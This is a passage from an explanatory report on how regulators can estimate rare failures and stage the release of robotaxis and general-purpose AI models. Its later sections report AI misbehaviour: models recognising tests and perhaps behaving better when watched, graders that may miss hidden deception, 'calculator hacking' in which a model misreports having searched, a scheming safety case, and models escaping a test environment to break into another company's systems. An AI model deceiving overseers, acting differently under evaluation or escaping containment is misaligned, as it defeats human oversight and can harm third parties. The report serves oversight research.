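The conditions for lifting the order are less satisfactory. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV has not published a figure for how reliable the cars must be, and as of 18 November it had not given a timeline.

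A figure would be fairly easy to set. By the 3 / r rule, if Waymo's cars met 3,000 closures and entered none, the company could say with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. It could collect these cases with specialists at the wheel, as long as it recorded a failure whenever a specialist had to intervene. The closures would have to be different, though. Three cars entered the same one on Route 101, probably for the same reason, so 3,000 passes by a single closure would provide little evidence about how the cars handle others.

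### Cruise and the Cybercab

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permits partly because of what it told the regulator. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. According to the DMV, Cruise's first account left out the dragging. That month, the state suspended both permits listed as lost in the California State Assembly analysis.

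Any stopping rule depends on honest reports. Suppose a fleet is as dangerous as human drivers and the official will halt expansion after two serious crashes. If the company reports only half of its serious crashes, the chance that the official fails to halt expansion rises from 37% to 71%. A partial restriction like Waymo's also makes sense only while the regulator can trust the company's reports about the driving that is still allowed. Regulators can therefore reasonably punish concealing a crash more severely than the crash itself, since otherwise a company could gain by hiding one.

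The federal regulator, NHTSA, began examining Tesla's Cybercab only once the cars were in service. The Cybercab has no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, reports that Zoox, which also makes a robotaxi without manual controls, had petitioned NHTSA and received approval in July 2026. Tesla certified that the Cybercab met all applicable federal standards instead of seeking an exemption, and put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September.

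NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an examination of the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards don't apply to the car. The inquiry concerns the vehicle's legal compliance rather than how well it drives, and opening it isn't a finding that Tesla broke the rules.

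Tesla told NHTSA that it would expand gradually to more vehicles and places, which resembles a staged release. But under federal self-certification, Tesla decides when to move to the next stage. If NHTSA concludes that the certification was wrong, it will have to act against cars that are already carrying passengers, and a withdrawal will be more disruptive the more cars there are. Keeping the fleet small until the inquiry ends would limit that disruption, and would do Tesla little harm if the certification is sound and the inquiry is quick.

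## Estimating rare failures of general-purpose AI

Most methods described so far start from a count of failures per mile, but general-purpose AI has no natural unit like the mile. A developer can count failures per message, per conversation or per finished task, and the choice greatly changes the measured failure rate. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out a job by itself, has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious mistake at each step. If a typical job takes 300 steps, about one job in 3,300 will include such a mistake.

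Most tasks have no human benchmark. The police record car crashes, but nobody records how many times office workers delete the wrong files per million tasks, so a claim that a model is safer than a person is usually impossible to check. The mix of tasks also changes after release, because people find new uses for the model.

The scale is also much larger. By the 3 / r rule, showing with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one task in a billion takes about 3 billion tasks without a failure. If people gave a model a billion tasks a day and it failed at exactly that rate, it would fail about once a day. A more typical test has about 1,000 tasks. Passing all of them shows, with the same confidence, that the model fails in fewer than about one task in 333, which would allow up to about 3 million failures a day at that volume.

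These volumes are realistic. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) warns that with so many messages, failures nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use. A service that large handles 3 billion messages in little more than a day, so the missing evidence can be gathered quickly, but only after release and only if somebody notices the failures.

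### Three different failure rates

A language model usually picks each word fragment of its answer partly at random. The same prompt (the text that a user gives the model) can therefore produce thousands of safe answers and then a harmful one. If p(x) is the chance that the model fails on prompt x, "failure rate" can mean any of the following:

- p(x) for one particular prompt;
- the average of p(x) over prompts drawn from a distribution that the researchers state, such as a benchmark;
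- the average of p(x) over real use, which is the model's residual risk.

Suppose a model answers 1 in 10,000 blunt requests for instructions to make a certain poison, and never gives the instructions otherwise. On a test set where half the prompts are such requests, its failure rate is 1 in 20,000. If one real message in a million is such a request, its failure rate in real use is 1 in 10 billion. Only this last figure is the rate at which the public will receive harmful answers.

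### One prompt, asked many times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, asked once | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
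|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a very accurate judge will make some mistakes over 10,000 answers to each request. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 50,000, about 18% of requests would seem to produce a harmful answer from a model that never gave one. That is almost exactly Olmo's figure, so the judge's mistakes may account for all of it. But if the judge was equally accurate for all five models, its mistakes can't have been more common than that, or Olmo's figure would have been higher. In that case, most of the flagged answers behind the other models' higher figures must really have been harmful.

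Asking every prompt 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, as researchers do for simulated traffic. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity towards harmful answers, sampled from that version, and reweighted the results to estimate the original model's failure rate. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method can estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers from ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of including a failure.

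They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of failure by a factor of 100 or more. A low failure probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low for another.

Much rarer failures need a stronger method. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) retrains a copy of the model to produce the failure more often, and penalises the copy for drifting too far from the original. The method was tested on two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and more than 300 events as rare as one in a billion. For the main group of events, at probabilities below 10^-7, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even including the retraining.

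Most of these events were harmless appearances of a particular word fragment in a short text. Yang and colleagues chose them because researchers can check their true probability. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every fragment it might write next, so they can add up the chances of the chosen fragment appearing for the first time, even if the model never writes it. By contrast, plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs to measure a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%.

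This is good evidence that the method works for events researchers can describe precisely, but much weaker evidence that it works for vaguer events such as "the agent destroyed important data". For vaguer events, they suggest training the copy towards a condition the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command. If the agent could also destroy data by overwriting it, the copy might rarely do so, and the estimate would probably be too low. Stopped lorries caused the same problem in the driving simulation.

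The estimates are also imprecise. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for a typical event rarer than 10^-7 fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. At a billion tasks a day, an estimate of one failure a day could therefore mean anything from one every 16 days to 16 a day. That is precise enough to rule out thousands of failures a day, but not to choose between two similar models.

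Another approach leaves the model unchanged. Liu, Didier and colleagues pause the model partway through its answers, copy the answers that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others, much as subset simulation restarts from near misses. Dorman and colleagues repeatedly edit a finished answer, and demonstrated this on a tiny model that writes children's stories. Yang and colleagues tested the editing method on events with known probabilities, and it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

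### Prompts drawn from a stated distribution

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from a small test to a much larger number of prompts. For each prompt x, it measures p(x), the probability that the model produces the behavior being tested for, rather than recording only a pass or fail. This probability is usually above zero even for prompts that seem not to produce the behavior. The paper then tracks how the highest p(x) grows as the number of prompts increases.

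They found that ln(1/p) for the most dangerous prompt tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If it falls from 8 for the worst of 100 prompts to 6 for the worst of 1,000, the forecast assumes that it will keep shrinking to three-quarters of its value with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts | ln(1/p) for the worst prompt | Chance that the worst prompt produces a failure |
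|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 3.4% |

The researchers fit the trend to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. They tried this on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the right answer 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve.

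They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 requests, which can be high even if each request is unlikely to produce one. If each of 500,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, about five will.

An official should treat these forecasts as early warnings. To save computing, Jones and colleagues mostly forecast the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a smaller experiment with any useful instructions also went fairly well. They checked forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test, but a billion prompts is a million times as many as 1,000. In the example above, the forecast of 34% for the worst of a billion prompts assumes that ln(1/p) shrinks to three-quarters of its value with each further tenfold increase in prompts. If it shrank to nine-tenths instead, the true probability would be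 4%.

Some methods for estimating rare failures can make a system look safer than it is. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied small models and probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. Methods that search for triggering prompts often found none and estimated the probability as exactly zero, although it was above zero. Another method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu argue that the best choice depends on how harmful each kind of error would be, so a method that overestimates may be suitable for a catastrophic risk. An official should not accept zero as a failure rate without asking what the search could have found.

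The estimated rate of a rare failure can depend as much on the choice of prompts as on the choice of model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, which uses subset simulation to estimate how often a model's answer runs on for at least 20,000 word fragments or becomes extremely repetitive. Each prompt is randomly built from 40 word fragments in a chosen model's vocabulary. With one common set of prompts, the rate of runaway answers among ten open models ranged from 0.13% to 100%. For one of them, Nemotron Nano 9B, the rate was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from another model's.

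Eshra and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate how common these failures are in deployment, and they are clearly right. A safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts they sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that the prompts bear little resemblance to ordinary use. But a fixed set of prompts is useful for comparing two models, or two versions of one model, and RareTrap needs no access to a model's internals. Using 3,700 prompts, it estimated a failure rate of about 1 in 3,000 for Claude at its high reasoning setting.

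Common, mild failures also matter, because a model that often makes small mistakes is hard to rely on for long jobs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. They reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so the problem was mostly inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

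The exam uses questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so its error rates are probably higher than for easy questions in general. The gap between the two scores is more useful. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time at each step would finish a 20-step job without an error only 54% of the time. An official who reads a benchmark score should therefore ask whether it measures success on a single try, on at least one of several tries, or on every try.

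### Forecasting failures in real use

OpenAI has the conversations needed to study real use directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a simple method:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
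3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use automatic graders to count each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

Driving simulators also need the check in step 5. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about what the model had done. For the most recent release, GPT-5.4, the researchers committed to their predictions before looking at the results.

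When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, covers only some of the categories. In those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, barely better than chance.

The simulation did less well at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it was about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better mainly in categories where the rate changed substantially, with a smaller error in 8 of 11. Officials most need to know about these categories, but nobody can tell in advance which they will be.

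The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, so that any remaining difference had to come from the simulated setting. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real setting perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

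In He and colleagues' scheme, this is the gap between the simulated system and the real one. It was larger than the gap between old and new conversations, which is encouraging because engineers can fix a software mismatch, and OpenAI says it has since dealt with the main suspected cause. But until another round of predictions confirms the fix, officials should allow for errors of around 20-fold.

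The method also can't reliably detect very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) sets the detection limit for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. At a billion conversations a day, a failure just below that limit would happen nearly 30,000 times daily. The paper presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and the method would be a poor replacement for them.

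Outsiders can make similar but less accurate estimates from public data. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. A regulator or university could still use such estimates to notice if a company's published rates were far too low.

### What changes after release

A model's failure rate can rise without the model changing, because people start using it for different tasks. Suppose a model fails once in 10 million ordinary chats, but once in 10,000 tasks that involve editing a user's files. If those tasks grow from 1% to 10% of its use, the overall failure rate rises about ninefold. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single release was in use than from one release to the next, although adjustments OpenAI made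 during that time may explain part of this. They warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Old conversations also contain only what people said to the old model. Once users find that a new model can manage their email, they will start asking it to, and those requests won't appear in any sample of last month's chats. Exchangeability fails in the same way when pedestrians react to a car that drives differently. Releasing the new ability to a small group first would supply some of the missing conversations.

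Long sequences of actions are harder to simulate than single replies. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to other software, and each result depends on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the other software's responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a checking model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code, past responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

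This is promising, but the checking model may have missed differences that would affect the agent's behavior. The original session is also less useful when the new agent does something the old one never did, which may be when the risk is greatest.

The average failure rate in real use is much less relevant when people are trying to make the model fail. If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, somebody who sends it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. They can also reword the prompt or share a version that works. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers, but real attackers do. For deliberate misuse, an official should ask how many attempts a determined person would need, what they would cost, and whether the company would notice and block the account before one succeeded.

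### When the grader or the test misleads

People can't read a million replies, so automatic graders count the failures. Suppose a model's true failure rate is one in a million and its grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. The grader will flag about 101 replies in every million, making failures look about 100 times as common as they are. People can correct this fairly easily by reading the flagged replies. Failures that the grader misses are a much bigger problem, because people would have to find them among the roughly 999,900 replies it didn't flag.

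Companies can estimate how many failures they miss by planting known ones, but this works only for kinds of failure somebody has thought of. To detect deception, OpenAI's graders also read the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues accept that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, and the graders would then miss more deception.

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each of the model's transcripts came from a test or from real use. The copies classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of transcripts from real use. They often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

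In alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. The researchers' monitor also flagged this as affecting the model's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated deployments. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one. But if a model does behave better during tests, more tests of the same kind won't show how often it fails in real use, because even 3 billion passes would bound its failure rate only in situations that look like tests.

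Deployment simulation mostly avoids this problem because its prompts come from real people. On all three of the researchers' measures of test awareness, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. The worst failures are harder to test this way. Few ordinary conversations give a model the chance to steal a password or disable its own monitoring, so testers have to invent such situations, which are the easiest for a model to recognise as tests.

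## Deciding on general-purpose AI when a failure could be permanent

Staged release works for driverless cars for four reasons. A crash hurts only people nearby. It is visible, because somebody usually calls the police. Society survives it, so regulators can learn from it. The company can also withdraw its cars, as Waymo did from freeways.

General-purpose AI meets these conditions in most everyday uses, such as when a model gets a recipe or a tax question wrong, but its worst failures might not. A failure is unrecoverable if nobody can undo the harm or if nobody can withdraw the system. Every road death is permanent for the victim, but the harm meant here is on a scale that a society couldn't repair.

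### Testing the four conditions

The same model runs in millions of conversations at once, so a fault in one update can reach users in many countries on the same day. Failures can also stay hidden. A program a model wrote may contain a security hole that nobody notices until an attacker uses it, and a person who plans an attack with a model's help has good reason to conceal it.

A small first stage may therefore show very little. Suppose one user in a million would try to use a model for a mass-casualty attack. A trial with 10,000 users has a 1% chance of including such a person, so it will almost certainly end without an attack, whether or not the model could help someone carry one out. A full release to 100 million users would include about 100 such people.

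The most disputed condition is that society can survive a failure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives biological weapons made with AI and loss of control over autonomous systems as examples of harm that could be irreversible or global. Industries such as aviation became safer partly by learning from accidents, but a society can't do this if it doesn't survive the first one. There is also no record of such disasters from which to calculate how likely one is.

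A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But withdrawing a model doesn't retrieve the instructions people have saved or the software it has written.

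### A release that nobody can withdraw

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights and permanently loses control of the model, because people can copy the files, alter them and pass them on.

Moonshot, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Before the announcement, it removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the increase between the two models.

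Moonshot was right to curb the Kimi model's hacking ability before publishing the weights, since it couldn't correct them afterwards. But the protection may not last, because other people can train the published model further, including on the kind of material Moonshot took out. The model is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), so few people could run it at home, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could rent the machines.

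Moonshot first offered the model in its own apps, from about 24 October, and the weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Until then, Moonshot could have blocked abusive users or withdrawn the model, but an attacker could have waited for the weights.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises Moonshot's frankness about the hacking tests, but points out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it released the weights. Outsiders could therefore start looking for serious problems only when the company could no longer fix them. It would be better to give the weights to independent testers first and ask them to restore the missing ability by retraining the model. An official should judge the retrained version, because somebody else could produce it too.

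Open-weight release lets researchers study the model directly, lets a hospital use it without sending records to another company, and gives people who defend computer systems the same hacking skills as attackers. The added risk depends on what is already public, since a second model with the same abilities gives attackers little new. But every company can make this argument. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

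### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Before an irreversible step, decision-makers may receive an estimate that the risk of disaster is extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that they shouldn't take such a number at face value. It is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

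P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, and if it is, the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10^-6

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the disaster did happen, a flaw in the argument would be about a thousand times as likely as bad luck to explain it.

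| Risk claimed in the report | Total risk, with the same chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a million |

The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, but it keeps the total for very small ones from falling much below one in a million, however low the calculated probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the argument to courts, mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. With the same chance of a flaw, the total risk would still be one in a million.

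The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that lives depend on their arithmetic.

Physicists have miscalculated when the stakes were high. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

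A closer parallel is the safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. Some people had worried that the collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One calculation put the risk below 2 × 10^-9 a year, but it took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there was a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in the report's argument. The report had relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived, however high the risk. The report's conclusion still held, because the researchers' corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at below 10^-12 a year.

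### Replies to the argument

If the claimed risk is 30%, a mistake in the estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so correcting nearly any serious mistake would raise it.

Another objection is that any argument might be flawed, so no evidence could ever be enough. Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments help. A second, fully independent argument with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would cut the total risk in the example to about 2 in a billion. Independence is as hard to achieve here as in a driverless car's safety case. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw that invalidates both arguments would raise the total risk to about 1 in 10 million.

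This reasoning doesn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no known way it could, and not dropping it is just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel. This argument applies only partly to AI, because people have described plausible routes to disaster both from releasing a model and from leaving the field to a less careful developer.

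Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be wrong. But even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's figure is right, the overall estimate is 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of the risk of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this risk is for colliders. In the example, lowering it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would reduce the total risk from 1 in a million to 2 in a billion. The method therefore can't supply a reliable total, but it does show that the next question to ask is what would happen if the company's main argument were wrong.

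Safety arguments for general-purpose AI are much less secure than the physics. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's safety argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of a permanent disaster if it is. The total risk is then at least 1 in 1,000, even if the company's tests support a smaller figure. The best way to reduce it is to look for flaws in the argument, or to limit the release so that a flaw would matter less. Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether the same method correctly predicts smaller, more common failures. OpenAI's 21-fold error on one mild kind of misbehaviour suggests this check is worth making.

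### Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

According to Stelling and colleagues, developers have three main ways of arguing that a model is safe. They may argue that the model can't do the dangerous thing (an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (a control argument), or that the model is unlikely to try (an alignment argument).

Control arguments offer little assurance about an open-weight model, because whoever runs it can leave out the external safeguards and weaken the built-in ones by retraining it. Alignment arguments don't help much either when the danger is that a person will ask the model for something harmful. The case for publishing weights therefore depends mainly on showing that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm.

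For the strongest models, developers can no longer argue in some areas that the model lacks dangerous abilities. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to base its case for release on safeguards.

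The most detailed public test of an inability argument comes from Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. The claim was that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The argument had two steps:

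- to cause such harm, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation;
- Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on tests of these abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.

Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model didn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks. The results only weakly supported the more important claim that the model lacks these abilities in real use. The tests were proxies for real use, and nobody had shown how well they predicted the model's behaviour with the tools and information it would have when deployed.

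Weak evidence of safety is of limited use when the harm may be permanent. Suppose an official is 90% sure that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The model then fails a test that models without the ability always fail and models with it fail half the time. The official should now be about 95% sure that the model lacks the ability. If the ability would carry a 1% chance of permanent disaster, the remaining risk is about 1 in 1,900.

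Barrett and colleagues also questioned the first step of DeepMind's case. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks were enough to cause this damage, without any stealth. Although these were accidents and DeepMind's case concerned deliberate sabotage, a saboteur would hardly need more skill than somebody who caused the same damage by mistake.

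Only the CrowdStrike example fully fits the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. The reviewers had to write that definition because DeepMind's paper didn't include one. The paper also didn't make clear whether "internal deployment" covered a small research group or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone had used the case to make a decision.

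The reviewers rightly credit DeepMind with publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. Their most serious general point is that an argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities holds only until models gain them. Developers are working to improve models' planning and understanding of their own situation because customers want both, so a safety case needs to state which new results would invalidate it.

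### Repairing safety cases for AI

Other critics think that AI companies use the term "safety case" without the engineering behind it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that most published safety cases for advanced AI begin when the model is finished and rest on tests that found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of design decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument for its safety.

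They propose identifying hazards and deciding how much risk is acceptable first, then changing the design or training to reduce the risk, and keeping the safety case up to date until the system goes out of use. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from its training data is a small example of this approach. The maker of an open-weight model cannot complete the final stage, because it can never take the model out of use.

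In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful that methods from aviation will carry over. An aircraft has a fixed design and engineers know most of the ways it can fail, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it. If a business builds a product on another company's model, that model may change without notice. The paper proposes standard templates and a safety case that updates itself as new test results arrive.

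Templates for safety cases should make omissions easier to spot. Their worked example is an AI tool that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. That tool has one job and can be compared with human evaluators, so the example offers little guidance on a model with thousands of uses. A safety case that updates itself is useful only while somebody can still act on the updates.

Decision-makers may also misunderstand a complete safety case or not read it, particularly if an AI wrote much of it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want the person who approves a release to show that they understand the system, the argument and the decision. Examiners would ask them to explain the argument, reason from it, predict what would happen in new situations, and challenge and revise the argument. The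 researchers have designed such tests but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers. Even so, it would take little effort to ask an executive what result would have changed their mind.

### What companies and governments require now

AI companies describe how they manage severe risks in documents called safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The scores measure what companies promised in writing in 2025, and their actual behavior may be better or worse.

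Some of these promises now have legal force. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to submit a framework to regulators, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit both sets of rules. The company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Ord's question applies to those estimates.

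OpenAI has also moved its checks earlier. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any advanced reinforcement learning run. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be hard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release.

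Checking models earlier makes sense because they can cause harm before they are released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models in an internal security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face.

A safety review matters only if it can stop a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), which follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model. Outsiders still can't read the evidence behind those requests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a partial remedy, in which four outside research groups work inside the company to evaluate its models and safeguards.

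Anthropic has chosen to slow down, and its chief executive announced the measures in November (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Security matters a great deal here because Anthropic can withdraw its own models, but a stolen copy of the weights could be impossible for anyone to withdraw. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

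| Measure | Length | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| US government access, under a voluntary framework | Up to 30 days | Public release |
| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model |
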